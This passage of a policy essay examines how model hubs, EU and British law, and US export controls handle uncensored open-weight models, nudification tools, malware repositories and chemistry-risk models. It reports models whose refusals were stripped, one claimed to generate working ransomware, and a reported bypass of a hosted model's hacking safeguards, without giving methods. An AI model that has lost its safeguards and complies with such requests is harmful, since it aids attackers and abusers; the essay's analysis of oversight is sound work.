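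Two days after the report came out, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked how many such tools the company had identified and how many it had removed, figures needed to judge its enforcement. She also cited two statements that WIRED had obtained from the company. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and it said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the European Commission was also examining the report's findings.

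The company's technical claim may be correct, since each Space runs its owner's code and one filter for all of them could be difficult to build. But the company could also periodically test whether each application complies with a forbidden request, and disable those that do. AI Forensics says in a 5 August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that it built a prototype of such a test and ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces, where it identified applications that could produce the images. If that holds up, much of what remained available in the Spaces was there because nobody had checked, and the difficulty of recalling published weights had little to do with it.

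### Malware and models advertised for hacking

Malicious software is a simpler target for removal. In spring 2026, a repository posing as an OpenAI privacy tool infected Windows computers with a program that stole passwords and other data. It reached the top of the hub's trending list with about 244,000 recorded downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The uploader had probably inflated the number. Hugging Face disabled the repository, and there was no dispute over whether it should.

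Malware is also easier to search for. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public models on the hub that November and found five with malicious content. The hub disabled them, but one copy was still available from Ollama, a separate service that distributes models for home use. If the account is accurate, one person can search the entire hub for a known kind of malicious file. No similar scan exists for missing refusals, because an uncensored model contains only weights, like any other model, and a tester has to run it to see how it behaves.

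Models advertised for hacking are harder to classify. Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November article for Transformer, that a model that has merely lost its refusals was not necessarily designed for any of this. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as lacking safeguards.

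In early October Hugging Face removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The model was a derivative of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. Another uncensored GLM-5.3 derivative by the same uploader stayed up behind a gate that asks visitors to accept conditions. Other uploaders' models with similar advertising also stayed up, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others. The advertising may have counted against the removed model, but if the company applies its rules consistently, it cannot be removing models for advertising alone.

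Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate set, complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, told him that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the altered models to everyone is a different matter. The developer of a program that removes safeguards replied that the change only makes a model answer. Both points can be true, since the same altered model can be used for security testing and for crime.

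Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, and Stokel-Walker thinks this makes Hugging Face's approach to uncensored models a more pressing issue. Nvidia could afford more moderators and automatic testing, but it also sells the chips that run open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the hub large and easy to use. It is too early to say which will matter more.

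### Whether the hub can work as a point of control

10a Labs argues that removing originals does little to reduce availability, and its count of copies supports that. But its data on applications suggest that convenience also affects use. The firm identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models, and their number began to rise in mid-2025, before the surge in new originals. The rise coincided with improvements to Ollama that made the models easier to install. Ollama was mentioned in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. If convenience drives use, removing the convenient copies should reduce it somewhat, even when other copies survive.

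Any effect of removing models would be limited if one hub acted alone. Much of the convenient supply already comes through Ollama, and Lin and colleagues found that 33% of their uncensored models had spread from Hugging Face to five other leading platforms. Hugging Face could block exact re-uploads by comparing files, but compressing a model again produces a different file. Several hubs would have to agree on what to remove and keep exchanging lists of those models. With only three redistributors, a company could negotiate with them and ask them to screen requests, but they could leave a hub that made this a condition.

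Civitai's ban is the clearest case of copies moving elsewhere, since more than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face. The ban may still have had some effect. Nobody seems to have counted how many models failed to reappear or how many of Civitai's users moved to Hugging Face to get them, and some people who would have used a tool they came across while browsing may not have gone looking for it.

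That effect would matter less for harmful chemistry. The applications 10a Labs describes are mainly for chat, hacking, document processing and erotic role-play, and it doesn't name chemistry as a category. Removing models, like the access checks proposed after the 2022 experiment, would mostly deter people who were unlikely to make a chemical weapon anyway.

Removal may be more effective against a specialised chemistry model than against a popular language model, which soon has copies in many accounts. An obscure molecule generator may exist in one repository with a few dozen downloads, and redistributors have little reason to convert it. If Hugging Face disabled that repository early, the model could become quite hard to find. But the company would first have to recognise it as dangerous, and users are least likely to report this kind of model.

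## European and British law on open models and banned AI tools

Most of the removals described so far depended on Hugging Face's own rules. European law can require a developer to test a model before release, a provider to withdraw it, or a hub to take it down. The main statute is the European Union (EU) AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates the developers of large general-purpose models but does not ban AI tools for harmful chemistry. A 2026 amendment does ban systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Britain has no general AI statute, but it has created criminal offences that cover tools of the same kinds.

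### Duties on developers who publish weights

The Act's rules on models cover only general-purpose ones, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much computing and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

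Developers of these models have four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two for free and open-source models. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer qualifies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, alter and redistribute the model and the developer does not make money from it. The remaining duties, on copyright and training data, do not address how people might use the model.

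The waiver ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety or security that could spread widely. The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate models on other grounds, such as the number of weights or the size of the dataset, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The developer then has all four basic duties, whether or not it publishes the weights. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

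The Act addresses chemical weapons at this level. Its preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the systemic ones, including the possibility that a model makes weapons easier to develop. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes the same group among the four that signatories must assess for every systemic-risk model. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it would accept, tests the model against that standard, and then reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code covers significant help towards a weapon, which is close to the idea of marginal risk.

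*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how the Code steers developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, because they cannot easily monitor an open-weight model after release. It reports that the French developer Mistral had committed to the Code. Meta declined to sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer, although Chinese models make up a large share of Hugging Face's downloads. Developers who do not sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but they can choose how.

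The duty to test for chemical risk probably does not cover most of the models that people can run at home. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). By that estimate, training a model with 27 billion weights, the size of Qwen3.8-27B, on 30 trillion tokens would take about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk, its developer would have to write a copyright policy and summarise the training data, but would not have to check whether the model could help someone make a poison.

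Specialised chemistry models also mostly fall outside these rules, because a model that outputs molecular structures or toxicity scores is not general-purpose, however much computing its training took. The Act separately exempts models that developers make and put into service solely for scientific research. The drug-discovery model in the 2022 experiment would probably have been outside the Act before and after researchers reversed it.

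### A worked example of the test for modifiers

In EU law, a downstream modifier is someone who alters another party's general-purpose model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the modifier becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

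Suppose someone fine-tunes the model from the previous example on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words. The number of weights is the same, so we only need to compare the number of tokens.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 30 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 10 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback threshold if the original compute is unknown | about 206 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
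| The fine-tuning | 100 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning in the example would have to be 100,000 times larger to reach the main threshold. A fallback threshold applies when modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original developer used. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The example still falls short of the fallback by a factor of about 2,000. Because the fallback here is some 50 times lower than the main threshold, a modifier who knows less about the original model oddly faces a stricter test.

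Small alterations can change a model's behaviour because the original training has already taught it language and a great deal of chemistry. A modifier who wants it to stop refusing only has to change how it responds. Özcan and colleagues note that people can alter a model's outputs by fine-tuning at minimal cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, reports that some institutions quickly made material changes to the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets. Merging and compression need even less computing, so redistributors would not normally become providers either.

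The Commission intended most modifications to fall below the threshold, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should write documentation, because a lower one would impose paperwork on thousands of small firms and hobbyists, but it is a poor measure of danger. The duties also depend on who makes the change. If the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the law treats the result as the same model and the developer's duties continue, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Someone else could make the same change without taking on any duties.

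The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it took. For most models this would achieve little, because the modifier would only have to document the change, summarise the added data and have a copyright policy for it. Modifiers of a systemic-risk model would have all the duties, including notifying the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. But many uncensored models come from accounts that have published only one model. It is also doubtful whether the Act covers hobbyists, because it defines supplying a product as something done in the course of a commercial activity, even when the product is free.

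### Recalling a model that people have already copied

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not change their core or their dates, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

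- Information. The Commission can demand a developer's documentation and test results.
- Evaluation. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model or appoint experts to do so. This is easier with an open-weight model, because the Commission can simply download it.
- Restriction and recall. The Commission can call on the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
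- Fines. A developer that breaks the rules or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In product safety, a recall is a manufacturer's request that buyers return a faulty product. The Act defines recall of an AI system as a measure intended to get the system back from its users or disable it. A company that hosts its model can do this by switching the model off. If the model has been published, however, a user who returns the file still has a copy, and the developer cannot disable that copy remotely.

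The word "aims" may mean that a developer could comply by making a serious effort, whatever the result. The developer could delete its own repositories, ask hubs to remove copies and tell companies to stop hosting the model. The effect would be much like a removal from Hugging Face.

The developer could not force redistributors to cooperate if it had used a permissive licence. Apache 2.0, a common choice for open-weight models, grants a copyright permission that cannot be revoked while the user follows its terms. The Commission could not easily force redistributors to cooperate either, because its powers over models apply to providers, and an account holder who only compresses a model is not a provider. The Commission would need to use another law to act against those copies.

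The threat of recall is probably more useful before release, because a large company that expects a fine has a reason to test its model properly and hold back the weights if the results are bad. The Commission does not seem to have recalled any model.

### The EU ban on sexual-imagery tools

The Council, which represents national governments, introduced the ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar one that month, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission had not proposed it. The ban became law in July and applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

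The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The rules differ for providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use it.

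A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the law if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers break the law only if they use a system in order to make the material, so they may use a poorly protected system for lawful work and are not in breach if it produces such an image by accident.

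The preamble lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The image-editing models that undressed a person after a single plain request in AI Forensics' experiment would probably fail this test.

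How the second situation applies to open weights depends largely on the phrase "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. If removing a model's safeguards counts as significant, a developer who publishes a well-protected model is not responsible for what others do to it. If it does not, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully publish a capable image model, since other people can remove whatever safeguards it has. The preamble says only that corrective measures should be reasonable for the way the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases. Someone who publishes an altered version as a system could also be liable as its provider, and the one-third compute test would not protect them, because it applies only to the duties for general-purpose models.

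The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, but the ban may have two other gaps. First, it applies to AI systems, and according to the Act's original preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A browser application on Hugging Face is clearly a system, but a file of weights, or a small add-on that adjusts an image model to depict one person, might not be. Second, the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so national criminal law governs those who make such images at home.

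The AI Office enforces the ban when the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. National authorities handle most other cases. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, the highest level in the Act. However, authorities may be unable to identify an anonymous uploader to fine.

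### The British offences

The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, criminalises making or supplying these tools. The table compares these offences with the EU ban.

| | EU ban | British offence: intimate-image generators | British offence: child abuse image generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | AI systems | Any "thing", including a program, electronic information or a service | The same |
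| Main test | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards | Whether a reasonable person would think the accused made or supplied it for this use | Whether someone made or adapted it for creating such images |
| Keeping a copy | Not covered | Not an offence | An offence |
| Maximum penalty | Fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover | Three years in prison | Five years in prison |
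| Start | 2 December 2026 | 29 June 2026 | No date set in the text as of late August 2026 |

The British offences can cover a file of weights, whether or not it counts as a system, because a "thing" includes electronic information. According to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), the offence on intimate images came from a government strategy on violence against women and girls and an amendment by Baroness Bertin. An accused person has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent others from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. This resembles the EU's safeguards test, except that in Britain the accused has to prove they took those steps.

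Of these laws, the ban on possessing a child abuse image generator comes closest to an effective recall. Once it is in force, anyone who downloaded such a model earlier and knowingly keeps it will commit an offence. The law exempts people who received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Police would still have to find the file, but would not have to show that the owner had used it.

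The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet explains that child abuse images were already illegal in Britain, but the models used to make them were not. It cites an anonymous web page with links to models that could depict 128 named victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against online child abuse imagery, found the page. The government says the new offence is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers, so it probably does not cover a general image model that someone could misuse.

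Both legal systems also make exceptions for testing. Under a separate provision of the British Act, ministers can permit organisations to possess the banned models to examine them, and the EU ban exempts evaluators where national law permits their work. Without such exceptions, the people best placed to check whether a tool was illegal would risk prosecution for doing so.

British courts can also try British nationals and companies for offences they commit abroad, and managers are liable if they consent to a company's offence or knowingly ignore it. A foreigner who uploads a model from another country is much harder to prosecute. Neither the EU ban nor the British offences have been in effect long enough to show how the authorities will enforce them.

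### What hosts must do

Under the British Act, an internet service such as a model hub commits no offence by storing a banned image generator for a user if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and if it promptly removes the file or blocks access once it does know. The Act sets no deadline in hours.

Services covered by Britain's Online Safety Act must have systems designed to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report by the person it shows or someone acting for them. They must do the same with any matching copies they identify. This duty began on 29 June 2026. It would not require a hub to remove the model that produced the image.

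In the EU, the duties of hosts come mainly from the Digital Services Act, which covers online services of many kinds. It works in a similar way:

- A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but must act quickly once it knows.
- It must let anyone report content electronically. A report that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal analysis counts as knowledge.
- It must give the uploader reasons for a removal, and tell the authorities how it has dealt with any order they send.
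- A platform that isn't a small business must suspend users who often post clearly illegal content, after a warning.
- A host must tell the police or judicial authorities if it learns of something that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

Authorities cannot impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. But a hub that chooses to search for illegal content in good faith does not lose its protection by doing so, so it cannot use that risk as an excuse for waiting until somebody complains.

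These duties apply only to illegal content, meaning content that breaks another EU or national law. The ban on nudification systems therefore affects hubs as well as providers, because from December a well-founded report about such an application can oblige Hugging Face to act. A report about a toxicity predictor normally would not, because no comparable law forbids offering one, though Hugging Face could still remove the predictor under its own policy. The duty to alert the authorities could apply if a user wrote in a public discussion that they planned to poison someone.

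### Why chemistry tools are harder to ban

Lawmakers banned sexual-imagery tools after deciding that the images were unlawful. Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force* records that new British offences on intimate images took effect on 6 February 2026. That was a few months before the offence that covers the tools. Chemists have lawful reasons to want nearly everything a chemistry tool produces, and the serious harm comes later, when somebody makes or uses the substance. A legislature could ban some outputs, such as detailed instructions for a weapon, but could hardly ban toxicity scores.

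The purpose of a sexual-imagery tool is also often obvious from its name, its sample pictures or the person it depicts. A court can apply the British "reasonable person" test to such a web page without technical help. An investigator can check the tool quickly by making one request and looking at the result. Chemistry models rarely offer such clues or allow such a quick test, and they depict no one who might find the tool and complain.

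A ban can protect lawful uses more easily when there are few of them. The preamble to the EU ban mentions clothing try-on tools, medical simulations and mammograms, and lets adults consent to images of themselves. By contrast, a ban on predicting toxicity would have to exempt most of the people who use such predictions.

Parts of the EU test could still work for language models. A chemical version would ban a chatbot whose provider intended it to help people make poisons, and would require other providers to have adequate safeguards against that result. Large companies that host their models could comply, and some already have such safeguards. The same uncertainty about "significant technical modification" would arise for open-weight models, and it would matter more because uncensored language models are already common.

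The test would not work for a toxicity predictor, which is designed to identify toxic molecules. Legislators would have to rely on intended purpose alone, as the British offence on child abuse image generators does. The police would then usually need messages, notes or purchases to prove what the model was for, and by then they might well have enough evidence to charge the owner with planning an attack.

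## United States export controls on model weights

The United States has no federal statute like the EU AI Act. Its government has mostly tried to restrict AI models through export law, which regulates the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and people. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued the first control on model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two hosted models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Neither measure covered weights that a developer had already published.

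### How export controls treat published information

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Department of Commerce, controls dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters look up their product's code on a control list. Whether they need a licence depends on that code, the destination, the customer and the customer's planned use. For some exports the Bureau applies a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses a licence unless the applicant gives a good reason for an exception. The State Department controls military items under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

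An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If an American shares controlled information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*).

Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, since a licence requirement could do little to keep foreigners from getting something anyone can download. The Commerce regulations treat software or technical knowledge as published once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further circulation, and posting it on an open website is enough.

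This exclusion has the odd result that a company may need a licence to export unpublished model weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but the regulations don't apply if it uploads the same file to Hugging Face, where anyone can download it, including that laboratory.

A gated model, whose uploader chooses who may download it, might not count as published. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a company's confidential test results generally don't count either. They add that even a model trained only on public data can combine it into something new, which the law might treat as controlled information.

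Commerce can also change the exclusion for published software. It has already made exceptions to it for some encryption software and for certain files used to make guns, so it could try to write one for model weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the first control on model weights. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, because developers need large clusters of them to train the most capable models. The Bureau added a control on weights because a thief who obtained them could immediately copy them and send them anywhere.

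The Bureau justified the controls partly by the risk of chemical weapons. For example, it said a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts design and produce weapons by giving them protocols and troubleshooting advice.

The rule created a new code, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporting them to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. The Bureau would presume denial for most destinations and approval for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

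The threshold was ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A model with 27 billion weights would have to train on more than 600 trillion tokens to reach it, by the estimate used earlier for the European rules. That is about 20 times as many tokens as in the earlier example. Specialised chemistry models use far less computation than the threshold, so the rule would not have covered most models that fit the Bureau's chemical example.

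Open-weight models were exempt regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. The Bureau described this as consistent with its general practice and cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency, which had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time. The Bureau also wanted the controls to address only the most serious risks from frontier models. Closed models had historically been more advanced than open ones, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes, so a rule limited to closed models would still cover the most capable ones.

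That last reason depends on open models staying behind closed ones. The rule partly allowed for open models improving by also exempting closed models weaker than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This is a marginal-risk test, since guarding weights does little good when anyone can download better ones. Each stronger open release, including a foreign one, could therefore free some closed models from control. The rule included no measure for an open release that was itself dangerous.

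The rule did not restrict use over the internet either. A foreign customer could keep sending requests to a hosted model, however capable, as long as the weights stayed in an approved place. The Bureau presented this as a way for other countries to benefit from American AI without holding the weights.

### Eighteen months without enforcement, then rescission

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Bureau announced that the Trump administration would rescind it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The Bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It objected to the burden on American innovation, which had little to do with whether controlling weights could work. The Bureau told its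 enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime and said it would publish the formal rescission in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The formal notice took much longer. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office concluded that the planned rescission was not yet final, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the text. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

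According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a draft replacement went to the White House for review in February 2026, and Commerce withdrew the draft in March. The control on weights was still in the regulations in July, and the article notes that Commerce could have revived it by starting to enforce it, without new rulemaking or notice. Commerce formally rescinded the rule on 16 November 2026. The rule had been in the regulations for 22 months, so it provides no evidence on whether licensing keeps closed weights from spreading.

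### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5.21 p.m. that Friday it received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes it as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

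The order covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A provider can often tell which country a request comes from, but not the user's nationality, so Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

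The deemed-export part of the order was unusual. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from these controls because of their effect on businesses in the United States. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

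The reasons for the order are still disputed. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and officials seemed to be worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) cautions that nearly everything known at that point was second-hand. He mentions a single-source report that officials were worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern.

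A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain "trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, 19 days after the shutdown. National Law Review reports that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in July and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The order applied even if Anthropic's weights never left its servers. Users sent text and received text back. Hoefer argues that the regulations work well when one person sends a file to another, but fit a continuously available service awkwardly. It is unclear whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself.

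The argument against treating access as an export is that the user never receives the controlled item. In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau treated renting out computing capacity as a service outside the regulations, because the provider was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology. The Diffusion Rule also required a licence for weights but not for access over the internet.

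There are two arguments for control. The first is that a model's answer can itself contain controlled technical information. Bloomfield and colleagues say that if a public model gave foreign citizens such information, the developer or the company running the model could be responsible for a deemed export. This argument supports requiring a licence for certain answers, but it does not obviously justify requiring one for every conversation, including those about cooking or tax. The second is that the government can control services as well as items. The order reportedly relied on controls on military-intelligence uses, which can restrict an American company's support for a foreign user even if the company sends no controlled file, but it is hard to see how these controls could cover every foreign user of a commercial chatbot.

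Anthropic complied immediately, so no court ruled on the order. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

People also disagree about when a model should need a licence. Hoefer distinguishes between an incremental-risk approach, which requires a licence only if the model lets an adversary do more than existing models do, and a capability-based approach, which requires one for any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence relied on incremental risk. The capability-based approach is easier to administer, because an agency can test a model without knowing what every other model can do. It also lets the government act before an ability has spread. But almost every leading model has some sensitive ability, so this approach could justify controlling nearly all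 of them.

For harmful chemistry, it is more useful to ask how much help a model adds beyond existing sources, because textbooks and older models already provide so much of the same information. This is also harder to answer, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the expertise to answer it for frontier models.

### What a government can switch off

The table compares the 2025 rule with the 2026 order.

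| | AI Diffusion Rule | Order to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What needed a licence | Exporting the weights of powerful closed models | Foreign access to two named models |
| Use over the internet | Not restricted | Restricted |
| Published weights | Exempt | Not involved |
| Legal form | Published regulation, open to comments | Private letter to one company |
| Notice before companies had to comply | About four months for most provisions | None |
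| What happened | Commerce never enforced it | Both models went offline; Fable returned after 19 days |

The order worked quickly because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on the Tuesday, Commerce could have told it to delete its repository and asked Hugging Face, which is also American, to remove copies. But the copies people had downloaded by Friday would have kept working.

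Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, since they are physical goods that a government can count and stop at a border. Restricting them might delay the largest models, but would do much less about specialised chemistry models, which a university group can train, or compressed language models that already run on home computers.

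Export controls could also apply just before release, while the developer still has the only copy. Commerce would then have to end the published-software exclusion for powerful weights. According to an article in Just Security, this would require developers to check who their users are and so destroy the core of open access. That is correct if the licence depends on who downloads the model. A rule could instead require only that the model pass certain tests, after which the developer could publish it for everyone. Such a rule would resemble ordinary pre-release testing, and export law would add little except the power to punish developers who skipped it.

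Just Security also notes that export controls do little about misuse at home. This seriously limits their value against harmful chemistry, because an American who uses an American model to try to poison people in his own town is not exporting anything.

An American export order also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing its own model, although the government has other tools for that, such as sanctions and blacklists. The day after the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. American government evaluators judged it comparable overall to a US model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review. People who had lost access to Fable could therefore download a somewhat weaker model that Commerce could not switch off.

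Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai timed its release in response to the order, as did the makers of two other announcements, in Brazil and Japan. Z.ai cannot have trained a large model overnight, so the order could have affected only the release's timing and marketing. Their broader claim, that sudden shutdowns give foreign customers a reason to choose models they can download, is more convincing. President Macron of France made much the same point that month, warning that an American off switch would harm American AI companies as well as their customers.

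They also overstate how many engineers the order would lock out of their own models. They argue that it would affect most engineers at leading American developers, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign.

### Controls on help with weapons

Other export rules apply directly to help with chemical and biological weapons, whether or not an AI model is involved. Bloomfield and colleagues, who write mainly about biology, describe three that matter for AI:

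- The Commerce regulations control unpublished technical information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, such as ricin.
- ITAR controls technical information about biological agents that someone has designed or modified for military use.
- Americans anywhere in the world may not knowingly provide a service that "may assist or benefit" the development or production of biological weapons.

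Similar restrictions apply to chemical weapons, and separate controls cover the chemicals and equipment. The rule on services is potentially the most important for open-weight models, because it covers what a person does even if the file is public. An American who knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme set up a freely available model could break this rule. Publishing a model openly would normally not break it, because the publisher doesn't know of a particular weapons programme that will use the model.

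Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these rules can hinder safety testing. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, specialists ask it detailed questions, check the answers for errors and test how easily a user could bypass its safeguards. The questions and reports may contain controlled information. Many of the best specialists come from Canada, Britain or the EU, so discussing the results with them can be a deemed export even if everyone works in San Francisco. One round of testing might need several authorisations from two agencies.

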